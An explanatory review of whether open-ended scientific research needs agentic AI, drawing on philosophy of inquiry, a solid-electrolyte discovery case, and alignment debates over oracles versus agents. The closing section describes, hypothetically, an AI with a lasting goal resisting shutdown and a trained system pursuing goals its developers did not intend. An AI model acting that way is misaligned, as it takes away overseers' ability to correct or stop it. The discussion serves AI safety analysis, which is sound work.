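# Whether open-ended scientific research requires agentic AI

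## What is in dispute: agents, predictors and the steps of research

Many of the AI systems that scientists use answer a researcher's question, such as what shape a protein folds into or whether a crystal would be stable. Some newer systems receive a goal and work towards it over many steps, reading papers, writing code, ordering experiments and changing their plans when results are poor. Their developers call them agents, or agentic AI.

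Some people think AI will transform research only once it can act as an agent, choosing questions and revising plans for itself. Others think people could keep those decisions and get much the same discoveries from systems that only predict and answer. They disagree most about open-ended research, which has no fixed target or final measure of success, so nobody can give a machine a score to maximise and leave it running.

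The question matters in large part because of safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the gravest danger from advanced AI, an irreversible loss of human control, comes from capable systems that pursue goals. They propose building a system without goals, which they call Scientist AI. Such a system would do little for safety if it could not do the science people want, because companies and laboratories would then have a strong reason to build agents anyway.

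Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and LawZero, the non-profit organisation he founded in 2025, favour AI without goals. On the other side are the developers of agentic research systems, including Google, with its AI co-scientist, and the research organisation FutureHouse, with Robin. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) survey such systems in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* and treat growing autonomy as the direction of the field. A third group is sceptical of autonomous science altogether. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) doubt it on technical grounds in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. Hosseini (2026), in the newspaper commentary *Does science need autonomous AI?*, would rather have AI check and strengthen human work than have humans check the AI's.

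### What makes a system an agent

A system has agency if it has a goal, can act on the world, and keeps pursuing the goal as circumstances change. A driverless taxi has agency because the passenger gives it a destination, it can steer and brake, and it finds another route when a road is closed.

Bengio and colleagues count intelligence, goals and the means to act as components of agency. They treat persistence as a requirement of having goals, since a system has to keep track of the outcome it has chosen in order to pursue it. Goals, means and persistence can each be missing. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent and have many wishes but cannot act on the world. Their example of a system without a goal is a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text, which does not favour one state of the world over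 another. Further training on human ratings usually does give such a model something like a goal. A system that starts afresh with every question lacks persistence.

Agency comes in degrees. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) breaks it into seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor, but it cannot plan. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both have some agency, as long as we keep in mind how little they have.

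Saying that an AI pursues a goal "of its own accord" can mean either that it chose the goal or only that it chooses the steps. An AI that chooses only the steps is still an agent. Chai and Railton note that people still set the end goals of most current AI agents, while the agents choose their own sub-goals and plans.

### Predictors, oracles, search tools and agentic research systems

A predictor outputs probabilities or estimates for a question and takes no action. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, is the best-known example.

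An oracle is a general question-answering system that can act only through its answers. The closest familiar example is a chatbot with web access and all other tools switched off, although its training on human ratings means it is not a pure oracle. Scientist AI would be an oracle that answers in probabilities. Wei and colleagues use "computational oracle" more loosely, for specialised models that each do one job, most of which are predictors.

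A search tool generates many candidates and scores them against a measure of success that people have fixed. GNoME, also from Google DeepMind, searched for new crystals this way, using computed stability as the measure.

An agentic research system is a language model given tools, memory and a control loop so that it can carry out several research steps without being told to do each one. The software that supplies these is called its scaffold. Wei and colleagues report that Coscientist, a chemistry system, looked up, designed and executed a reaction by itself.

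An oracle can easily become an agent without any change to the model. In the process Bengio and colleagues describe, someone asks the oracle what to do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, includes the resulting observation in the next question, and repeats. A chemist who asks the questions and ignores suggestions she thinks are foolish is the one pursuing the goal, but if a short script replaces her, the machine pursues it. A chemist who approves every suggestion without reading it is somewhere in between, probably closer to the script.

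### One project through the research loop

Research is a loop of choosing a problem, forming hypotheses, choosing and running experiments, interpreting the results, and revising or abandoning the plan. Much of the dispute is about who steers this loop by deciding what to pursue, what to try next and when to stop.

In a battery, charged atoms (ions) travel between the electrodes through an electrolyte, which in today's lithium-ion cells is a flammable liquid. A solid electrolyte could make batteries safer and let them store more energy, but it would have to let ions through, block electrons, withstand the battery's voltage and stay in close contact with the electrodes. In *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, Cheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) review the known families of material and find that none meets every practical requirement.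 Researchers also have no single number to optimise, so the search is partly open-ended, though less so than research that begins from curiosity alone.

*Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such search, by Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Two of the Microsoft researchers conceived the project. The team picked 54 elements and substituted them into known crystal structures, which produced 32,598,079 candidate materials. A predictor trained on quantum-mechanical calculations estimated that 589,609 of them would be stable. Filters for electrical insulation, voltage tolerance and lithium mobility reduced these to 147. Further filters for cost, softness and density left 23, of which 18 had compositions that nobody had reported before. The screening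 took less than 80 hours on about a thousand virtual machines.

People set those filters, and the settings mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues report that most known electrolytes, including two of the most studied, would have failed them.

The team then chose four yttrium chlorides to make in the laboratory. They ground the powders by hand, pressed them into pellets, sealed the pellets in quartz and heated them for five hours. Three of the four recipes produced the same compound, in a form that was already known. The fourth produced Na₂LiYCl₆, which matched the predicted structure. The team reasoned that sodium and lithium behave alike, so they also made a series of compounds with the two metals in different proportions.

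Na₂LiYCl₆ had a measured conductivity of 2.2×10⁻⁶ siemens per centimetre at 100 °C, against 6.0×10⁻⁸ for the parent compound without lithium. Chen and colleagues call this a gain of more than two orders of magnitude, but the ratio of the two values is about 37. The simulation had predicted 1.2×10⁻⁴ at room temperature, about 55 times the value measured at 100 °C, although heat should raise conductivity. The simulation may be wrong, the sample may be poor, or the ions may move by a different mechanism from the one assumed. Bisht and colleagues, who also use the electrolyte search as their running example, point out that someone has to interpret the raw electrical measurement, separating the material's own resistance from that of the boundaries between its grains and of the contacts. Chen and colleagues judged the series worth pursuing and went on testing it.

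People made all the decisions about this project's direction, and AI did the screening in the middle. The work could have been divided differently, and the table shows who or what could make each decision.

| Step | A person | A predictor or search tool | An agentic research system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Judges which obstacle to better batteries to attack | Estimates how far each improvement would help; does not settle which one to want | Selects an obstacle from the literature, under a broad goal such as "a safer battery" |
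| Forming hypotheses | Suggests a chemical family by analogy | Generates and ranks millions of compositions | Suggests a family, calls a predictor to rank it, switches family if the ranking is poor |
| Choosing experiments | Picks four targets from 23 | Ranks targets by likely success, or by how much each test would teach | Picks the targets and their order |
| Running experiments | Grinds, presses, heats, measures | Nothing: it has no means of acting | Sends instructions to a robotic laboratory |
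| Interpreting results | Decides what a 55-fold shortfall means | Gives a probability for each explanation on offer | Orders a further measurement to tell the explanations apart |
| Revising or stopping | Loosens a filter, changes the series or gives up | Estimates the chance that carrying on will pay | Changes or drops the plan without asking |

Some of what is in the predictor's column is already done in practice. *Machine learning-assisted discovery of many new solid Li-ion conducting materials* (2018) describes a model that learned from 40 materials and was better at picking out fast lithium conductors than the average PhD student in a poll. Cheng and colleagues cite more recent work that used a statistical method to choose the next trial and found unexpected synthesis conditions that raised the conductivity of another electrolyte. Less of the agent's column is done in practice in this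 field. Cheng and colleagues also cite a discussion of electrolyte agents, which found that most of them organise knowledge and workflow and are well short of running the loop unaided.

### Three claims about what research needs

"Research needs agency" can mean any of the following.

1. Research needs someone who pursues a goal. This is a claim about research, and a human scientist satisfies it.
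2. Some discoveries need that pursuit inside the AI. This is a claim about AI: for these discoveries, a person steering with the help of predictors and oracles would fail.
3. Human-directed tools could make the discoveries, but too slowly to transform science. This is a claim about speed.

The claim about research implies neither the claim about AI nor the claim about speed. Deriving either one requires the further premise that a person cannot steer the work for the machine, and which one follows depends on why. If no human could understand the work well enough to steer it, the claim about AI follows. If humans could steer it but could not keep up with the number and pace of decisions, only the claim about speed follows.

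Writers often skip the step from a claim about research to a claim about AI. Chai and Railton hold that "Inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry", which is a thesis about research, and then expect agency to become ever more central to AI. To connect the two, they cite AlphaZero, the game-playing program that grew stronger as its developers removed human input. It is a fair example of learning by acting, but chess has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, and open-ended research has neither. Cheng and colleagues write that electrolyte discovery "requires autonomous workflows", which sounds like a claim about AI, but they mostly give reasons to think that people would be slow: the space of materials is vast, its properties are interdependent and its experiments are expensive.

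Some opponents of agents also confuse whether science needs them with whether to use them. Hosseini argues that science does not need autonomous AI, but most of his reasons concern trust, hidden costs and the place of humans in science. These are reasons not to use agents, and a discovery could require agents yet not be worth the risk. Bengio and colleagues are more careful on this point. In their version of the research loop, the AI proposes informative experiments and humans carry them out. They deny that the AI must be an agent, which is compatible with research itself requiring agency.

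The claims also require different evidence. Experiments will do little to settle whether research needs someone with a goal, because people decided the purpose of even a fully automated laboratory. Philosophical analysis supports the claim if it shows that a result can be relevant only in light of some aim. So do historical cases in which a finding depended on one person's refusal to drop a question. A procedure that chose its questions by a fixed rule, with nobody pursuing a goal, and still kept making discoveries would be evidence against the claim.

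A single case would be enough to establish the claim about AI, which is only that *some* discoveries need an agent. But the case must show that the discovery needed an agent, not just that an agent made it. A comparison would show this, or come close, if skilled people steered the same model themselves, with the same tools and budget, and failed where the agent succeeded. Refuting the claim is harder, because examples of discoveries made without an agent don't settle whether future discoveries will need one. AlphaFold, for instance, proves only that predicting protein structures did not need an agent. A refutation needs a general argument that a person with a good enough oracle can match any agent.

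The claim about speed can be tested by measuring how much of a project's time human decisions take up. If they take up a fifth, a machine that decided instantly would make the project at most 1.25 times as fast; if they take up nine tenths, at most ten times as fast. In the electrolyte project the computing took days, but Chen and colleagues do not report how long people spent choosing filters and targets. A synthesis attempt in this field can take months, according to Bisht and colleagues, and replacing the person who ordered it does not make it faster. But scarce human attention also limits how many projects can run at once, and Bisht and colleagues, though they doubt present systems, accept that a shortage of expert judgement can hold science back. Laboratories with idle equipment and good candidates waiting for someone to decide would therefore be evidence for the claim, while queues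 for the furnace would be evidence against it.

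## Philosophical accounts of inquiry as the pursuit of a goal

The claim that research needs someone who pursues a goal is much older than AI. Several philosophers have described inquiry, the general activity of trying to find something out, as inherently involving an aim. If they are right, it seems to follow that an AI scientist must have aims too.

### Inquiry as an activity with an aim

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Charles Sanders Peirce describes doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and he calls this struggle inquiry. Inquiry begins with doubt and stops when the doubt ends, so its only object is to settle opinion. Peirce adds that writing a question down does not start an inquiry, because "There must be a real and living doubt". By that standard, a chatbot that lists research questions on request has not begun to inquire into them.

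On Peirce's account, inquiry aims to end doubt. Any firm belief does this, whether it is true or false, so a chemist who trusted an oracle completely would stop inquiring as soon as it answered, even if the answer was wrong. Peirce replies that clinging to an opinion does not work for long, because people keep meeting others who think differently and begin to doubt again.

In *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), John Dewey treats doubt as a feature of the situation as well as of the person's mind. For Dewey, inquiry turns an indeterminate situation, in which it is unclear what is happening and what to do, into a settled one. One of his examples is a fire alarm in a crowded hall. People have to find out where the fire and the exits are and form a plan, and the inquiry succeeds when acting on the plan resolves the situation. Dewey also thought that the problem takes shape during the inquiry,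 which matters for open-ended research.

The logician Jaakko Hintikka described inquiry as a game of questions put to nature. The inquirer cannot get a direct answer to her main question, so she asks smaller ones. At each turn she can either draw a conclusion from what she already knows or ask something new by observing or experimenting, and each answer becomes a further premise. Hintikka liked the example of the Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears. The questions are whether there was a dog in the stable (yes), whether it barked (no), and whom a watchdog does not bark at (someone it knows well), and the answers imply that the trainer took the horse. As in chess, the rules define only which moves are legal, and the skill is in choosing which question to ask next. In this model the inquirer needs a goal, but the source of the answers, whether nature or an oracle, does not.

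Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, considers what makes an action part of an inquiry. A detective and a trash collector might pick up the same objects at a crime scene, but only the detective is inquiring into who committed the crime, because only she is trying to find that out. In Friedman's terms, the question is on her research agenda, which makes her at least somewhat alert to information that bears on it. Philosophers disagree about the details of this state of mind. Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, defends the view that curiosity is a desire to know, against those who treat it as an attitude towards a question, but on either view a curious person is seeking something.

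### Why probabilities do not decide what to pursue

A scientist can work on a theory without believing it. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means spending time on it. In its early years, Galileo's physics solved far fewer problems than Aristotle's, so there was little reason to accept it. But it was progressing quickly, and Laudan thought that made it reasonable to pursue.

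Peirce had made a similar point in his account of abduction, the step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. In *On the Justification of Abduction*, one of a series of memoirs he outlined in 1902, he argues that all the substance of science comes from abduction, because induction only eliminates bad hypotheses. But abduction only proposes hypotheses for testing, and there are usually more of them than researchers have the resources to test. Peirce therefore calls the art of discovery "purely a question of economics". He thought researchers should test a hypothesis that takes two or three days before one that takes a month, even if the quicker one is much less likely.

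Testing the likelier explanation first can take longer on average than starting with one that is less likely but quicker to test. Suppose the electrolyte team wants to know why its material conducted so much worse than the simulation predicted. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the ions moved by an unexpected mechanism, which would take 30 days to test, and a 20% chance that the sample was poor, which would take 3 days. Assume that at most one explanation is right, that each test is conclusive, and that the team stops once a test confirms an explanation. Starting with the likelier explanation takes 30 + 0.4 × 3 = 31.2 days on average, compared with 3 + 0.8 × 30 = 27 days for starting with the less likely one.

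A predictor could supply all four of those numbers, but they settle the order of the tests only if the team wants an answer as soon as possible. If the team cared more about understanding ion movement than about this one sample, it might start with the mechanism. Nyrup's *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* builds on Peirce to develop formal models of which hypotheses are worth pursuing. These models come from decision theory, so they need a measure of how good each outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

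Pursuing a line of inquiry therefore requires an aim as well as predictions. But the team can state its aim in a sentence, and a program can then work out the order of the tests without wanting anything.

### From "inquiry has a goal" to "the AI has a goal"

These accounts suggest the following argument.

1. Inquiry is goal-directed: whoever inquires into a question aims to answer it.
2. Research is a kind of inquiry.
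3. So wherever there is research, someone or something aims to answer its question.
4. When an AI does the research, that aim must be the AI's.
5. So an AI that does research must have goals.

The third line, the claim about research, follows from the first two. The fourth is a new premise, and Chai and Railton need something like it to argue from the claim that inquiry is a form of agency to the claim that agency is important in AI.

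This argument is flawed because "does the research" can mean two things. If it means that the AI is the one inquiring, the premise is true by definition, but the conclusion is only that a system without goals does not count as an inquirer. Such a system might still supply every result a scientist wanted. If it means that the AI produces the results, the premise is false. Suppose Friedman's trash collector hands his bag to the detective, and she finds the murder weapon in it. The crime is solved even though only the detective was trying to solve it. Bengio and colleagues want a similar arrangement for Scientist AI, in which people have the aim and the system explains and estimates.

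The aim can also belong to a group. Peirce notes that an investigator, as a member of the scientific community, can wait five centuries for a verdict on a hypothesis, but as an individual must be ready to test it the next morning. A community can pursue a question for longer than any of its members live, so a system that contributes to the work need not have that aim itself.

Some social scientists would object to this way of asking whose aim it is. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people give one another in social settings, and that it makes no sense to look for it as a property of a single system. They also warn, rightly, that calling a model an agent can help its developer avoid blame. But whether a system keeps working on a problem when nobody sends it another question doesn't depend on what we call it, and the dispute about agentic AI is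 largely about whether science needs systems that keep working in this way.

### Whether choosing sub-questions requires caring about the answer

A defender of the fourth premise can reply that research is more than answering questions someone else has chosen. Holmes asked about the dog only because he wanted to know who took the horse, and someone who did not care who took the horse would have had no reason to ask. On this view, an AI that picks good sub-questions must care about the main question.

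This account conflates being able to tell which questions bear on the main question with wanting the main question answered, though the two usually go together in people. A librarian can tell a student which books bear on her essay without caring whether the essay ever gets written. Similarly, if the student gives a program the main question, it can estimate how much answering each possible sub-question would reduce the uncertainty about the main one. The student is still the one who wants the answer and decides whether to ask again.

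That answer works well when the main question stays the same, but less well in the cases Dewey had in mind, where the inquiry changes the problem. A battery chemist may begin by asking which solid conducts lithium best and end up asking why the contact with the electrode keeps failing. Calculating relevance to the old question will not tell her that the new one matters more. If she understands the work well enough, she can still choose between them herself, with an oracle's advice about where each would lead. If she did not, the choice would in practice pass to the machine, and the claim about AI would start to look plausible.

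In practice, a person who had to approve thousands of sub-questions would also slow the project down. If a script gave the approvals instead, the system would become an agent, as the chemist's oracle did, even if the system cared about nothing.

### Einstein's falling observer

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that a language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could not have invented general relativity. He takes his picture of discovery from a letter in which Einstein described a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deductions that can be checked against experience. Zahavy thinks today's language models can't make that jump.

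Zahavy uses Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. For example, the rule might be that sodium turns a flame yellow, the case that this powder contains sodium, and the result that the powder burns yellow. Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. Induction goes from many cases and results to the rule. Abduction goes from the rule and the result to the case, so a yellow flame suggests that the powder may contain sodium. Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule to explain a surprising result as abduction.

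He thinks language models are good at induction and improving quickly at deduction. He accepts that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. It might also catch the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann rejected nearly correct equations because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak, unchanging gravity.

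The assumptions are the problem. Most machine learning works by reducing the error in a system's predictions, and in 1907 Newton's theory had almost no error to reduce. Experiments had shown, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan.

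Einstein began by imagining a man falling from a roof. The man feels no gravity, and anything he lets go of stays beside him. Conversely, a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects hit the floor just as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, which became a foundation of general relativity.

Zahavy calls this manipulative abduction, in which the thinker finds a hypothesis by acting on a mental model. He distinguishes it from a plainer kind, which is inferring the most likely explanation from the available evidence. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* compares the plainer kind to a doctor matching symptoms to a disease, and reports that Zahavy thinks language models can do it. His paper is less consistent, because he writes in the abstract that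 generative AI lacks the mechanism for abduction altogether, but in the text he treats ARC as a test of the plainer kind. ARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few pairs of grids. Zahavy adds that the puzzles leave out the physical simulation behind Einstein's insight, so his case seems to rest on manipulative abduction.

A language model would not need the bodily experience that Zahavy stresses to make Einstein's argument. Einstein knew from experience what weight feels like, but he did not have to experience a fall. The argument needs only the fact that released objects behave the same way in both scenes, which Newton's equations already imply.

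Imagination is a better candidate for the missing ingredient. Zahavy proposes supplying it with a world model, a program that simulates surroundings and shows what happens when someone intervenes in them, for instance by cutting the cable of a lift. The AI doesn't need a goal for this, although Zahavy says the model allows "agentic intervention", which suggests that agency is what is missing. A physicist could cut the simulated cable herself, or an oracle could run the simulation to answer her question about what would happen.

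A simulator built on Newton's physics would not have been enough. It would show objects floating beside the falling man, but only because inertial and gravitational mass happen to be equal. Einstein thought this coincidence needed an explanation, and he extended the equivalence to all of physics, including light. Zahavy also recognises a "problem of intent", because Einstein was trying to build a model of reality rather than prove a theorem he had been given. He kept trying until 1915, through several sets of wrong equations. Agency matters most in this part of the story, but it could have come from a person rather than an AI. A physicist with Einstein's dissatisfaction could ask an oracle which exact coincidences in physics lack an explanation, and what principle might explain each one. Zahavy argues from a single historical case and ran no experiment, so we cannot know from his paper whether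 the oracle's answers would be any good.

### What conceptual analysis can settle

Conceptual analysis can settle the claim about research if "research" means a kind of inquiry. Discoveries can still happen without inquiry, as when a trash collector finds a murder weapon by accident. But someone has to recognise it as the weapon, which is much easier for someone who already wants to know who committed the crime.

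The claim about AI depends on what people can do with a good oracle, for example whether a physicist in 1907 could have recognised the equivalence principle in a list of a thousand suggestions, most of them wrong. We cannot answer that question, or settle the claim about speed, from the definition of inquiry. Peirce counted thought among the resources that research uses, along with money, time and energy, but we have to measure how much thought a given project uses.

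## Arguments that hard research requires planning toward a goal

AI theorists have argued since at least 2012 about whether an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, could do the hardest intellectual work. Most of them were worried about catastrophe rather than scientific progress, so their examples range from chess to curing cancer, but they were also asking how much people could do with a good oracle.

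### Tool AI and the planning oracle

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

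Karnofsky thought that tools and agents both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, and differ only in what they do next. A tool shows the user a summary of the calculation, while an agent carries out the action. *Tools versus agents*, an early reply, imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI might produce two plans, one to cure all diseases and one to kill everyone. A user shown both plans would know to reject the second, as long as the summary included the deaths.

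Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He called the tool a planning oracle and argued that for a hard problem, the calculation is itself a research project. For example, computer scientists needed thirty years of mathematics and programming and a cluster of computers to find out how to solve a Rubik's Cube in 20 moves. An oracle would have to do original research and write its own code before it could display anything better than the best human solution.

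This shows that answering a hard question can take a long search toward a goal. But the search can stop once the oracle has an answer. People also directed the work on the cube for thirty years while the computers ran their code, so the example does not show that the machine had to direct it.

### Obstacles that nobody can foresee

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the Singularity Institute's later name), gives a more general argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Long tasks involve unexpected obstacles. A system that switched to a new target at every obstacle would rarely finish a task, so anything that reliably finishes must keep re-aiming at the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about what the system feels. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend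 apples, but we might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

In a comment on Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), Soares argued that planning for the obstacles in advance is impractical, using the example of a biologist whose next experiment depends on the results so far. Suppose she will do ten experiments in a row, each with five possible results. A complete plan has to name the next experiment in 1 + 5 + 25 + … + 5⁹ = 2,441,406 situations. If she decides as she goes, she faces only ten of them. A surprising result may also force her to rethink her concepts, and a complete plan would have to include that rethinking for millions of results that never happen.

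Soares concludes that an oracle asked for such a plan will do one of four things: fail to find one, run out of memory or time, propose running another system that reacts to results as they arrive, or ask to be given the results and suggest one step at a time. In the last case, he thinks calling the system an "oracle" only reassures people, since the system is really doing the steering.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He argued that a system may be equally good at identifying which action would produce the most X and which would produce the most Y, without wanting either. Another commenter added that someone can ask the system again whenever something unexpected happens. (As with the chemist's oracle, it matters whether a person or a script does the asking.) The same commenter imagined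 a six-month project in which a person rates each hour of the AI's work by how much it seems to help. An AI trained on those ratings would probably aim for a good rating each hour rather than for the outcome six months away, though the commenter accepted that it might also perform worse.

I think Soares is right that something has to react to the results. But in the electrolyte project, a person has plenty of time to do that, since each sample spends five hours in the furnace. His argument supports the need for agentic AI only where the scientist cannot judge the next step.

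Commenters on Raemon's post disagreed about a similar question in chess: whether a beginner with a perfect instruction book could beat Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player. One thought the beginner's slow calculation and frequent blunders would be the limiting factor. Another thought the book might teach a hundred new concepts, each so clear that the beginner would need far less calculation. A scientist with a very good oracle may be in the beginner's position, although a bad experiment usually sets her back less than a blunder does a chess player.

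Some evidence links adaptability to success at long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability in AI agents. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. The researchers call their results preliminary, and better models tend to do better at most things, so the correlation may not mean that adaptability caused the higher SWE-bench scores.

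### Systems that choose what they learn from

Another argument is that a system can learn more by choosing its own data. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, and also cheaper because they need fewer people. A tool trained on a table of chemical compounds, labelled by whether each made a useful drug, can only give its best guess from that table, while a system that chooses its next test can pick the compound it would learn most from. A model learns very little from most extra data because it could already predict the result.

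The gain can be large. Suppose the crystal structure in the electrolyte team's series of sodium and lithium compounds changes at some unknown proportion of the two metals, and the team wants to locate the change to within one percentage point. Making a sample at every whole percentage takes 99 samples. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes seven, because 2⁷ = 128 is more than 100. Gwern cites the general result for a toy problem, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Repeated halving requires a single change point and tests that are never wrong, so real experiments usually gain less.

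Gwern's best-known case is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to about professional level. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it explored positions that never occur in human games.

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose only to answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act. But the proof compares an agent with a tool alone, and in research a scientist would be using the tool. A chemist can follow the halving rule by hand. If a predictor gives an uncertainty estimate for each compound, she can test the most uncertain one. Gwern doubts that more data will help a tool much, because people tend to give it more of what it already has. That is a good objection to collecting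 data without checking where the tool's predictions are uncertain.

However, people could not make all the choices Gwern has in mind, because there are far too many. He counts as actions the choices a program makes within its own computation, such as which parts of the input to concentrate on (a mechanism called attention), how long to keep computing and which examples to train on next. But a system can make choices like these without acting on the world or pursuing a goal there. AlphaFold, for example, uses attention and is still a predictor.

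Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks the choices that research requires are made in the system's train of thought. *In defense of oracle ("tool") AI research* (Byrnes, 2019) argued that people should develop question-answering systems rather than riskier agents. Byrnes has since come to doubt that such systems would be powerful enough, because he thinks a system can't invent new ideas without trying to. A chemist puzzling over why her electrolyte conducts 55 times worse than predicted might try an explanation, see that it doesn't fit, look for an analogy and return to an earlier assumption. For Byrnes, deciding what to think about next is a kind of action, and a thinker gets better at it by finding out which thoughts lead to progress.

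Of these arguments, Byrnes's most directly supports the claim about AI, because a person could hardly approve each of a machine's thoughts, especially if the machine had invented concepts the person lacked. His argument is also hard to test, because it concerns the ability to figure out an unfamiliar idea as one works and, as Byrnes points out, an AI may already know how to do any particular task it is given. Soares has suggested training a model only on text from before 1991 and seeing whether it comes up with certain later ideas in AI safety. Even if Byrnes is right, the AI has to keep trying only until it solves the puzzle, which a person could have set.

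### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, offered an alternative to the single agent. He observed that research and development already consists of many separate tasks, and expected AI to automate them one by one. Each AI service would deliver a result within a limited time and budget and then stop. Together the services could cover almost any task, including the development of better services. They could also help with planning. Some would propose designs, others would criticise them, and people would choose among them.

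In the electrolyte project, one service might propose compositions, another predict their stability and a third make them. The third could be a small agent that, if a compound fell apart at one temperature, would try other temperatures until it succeeded or the budget ran out. So Drexler can accept what Soares says about obstacles within a task and still deny that any one AI must have the whole project as its goal.

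Some obstacles aren't covered by any task. Every service might do its job perfectly and the battery could still fail at the contact with the electrode, which nobody had asked about. Drexler's scheme relies on people to notice this and change the question. They can ask the services for help, and the scheme works as long as people are good at noticing such problems and changing the question.

Gwern gives a reason to worry that they won't be. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch mistakes. Later, the players mainly chose among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, teams increasingly won because a human on the other side made an error, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. Human steering can therefore go from useful to harmful as programs improve. Chess players can see from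 their results when their choices are hurting their play. But steering open-ended research includes deciding what would count as success, and no record of wins and losses can show that a person is worse at that than a machine.

### How far the planning argument reaches

In Raemon's dialogue, one speaker imagines every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. The speaker argues that most plans near the top involve pursuing goals and gathering resources, so the difficulty and the danger are in the search for a plan, even if an oracle only writes the plan down. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied by substituting other tasks for the cancer cure, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same form, but it clearly fails for chess, and Ngo guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.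 He was willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy, and asked why curing cancer should be grouped with that task rather than with the other two.

One commenter answered that it depends on how hard the task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo agreed that these matter, but asked why the danger should begin at that level and not at tasks half or ten times as tricky. Soares conceded that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer.

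Ngo also drew on the history of AI. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, which he wrote in 2021 after a series of conversations with Yudkowsky, starts from the observation that AI has met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. During the conversations, he argued that evolution shaped humans to survive and compete, and hardly at all to do science, so an AI might surpass us at science while being much less of an agent. Yudkowsky replied that these abilities have more in common than Ngo supposed, just as a system that has learned to drive red cars will be very close to driving blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted that.

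Yudkowsky made an exception for formal mathematics, where a computer can check the proof. He thought a superhuman theorem prover that was not an agent was plausible, though some outer program would have to direct its search. He thought science was harder because people have to judge the results, the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, and, on many views of science, it also has to design experiments. Designing one means searching for an arrangement of equipment that would give different results under different hypotheses, which is a kind of planning. He put a system that only analysed other people's data somewhere between mathematics and active science. An oracle could do the planning he describes and leave a person to decide whether to run the experiment, so his point is mainly about what the oracle must be able to think about.

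### Goals for a task and goals that last

The arguments about obstacles and learning show at most that hard research requires a goal that lasts as long as the task, like a chess program's. The program pursues checkmate however its opponent plays, and it has nothing left to pursue when the game ends. An AI that wanted a world with better batteries just as persistently would have a reason to keep working after the project ended and to prevent anyone from switching it off.

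Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system trained to finish long tasks may end up pursuing something other than what its developers intended, much as evolution selected humans for spreading their genes and humans then invented birth control. Such a system would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. Christiano accused him of using "want" in two senses. He argued that if an AI will pursue whatever the prompt asks for, its user can change what it wants by changing the prompt, and that the usual fears about AI assume people can't do this. One of Soares's defenders replied that the prompted system still wants things to some degree, and that whether people can control its wants is a separate question.

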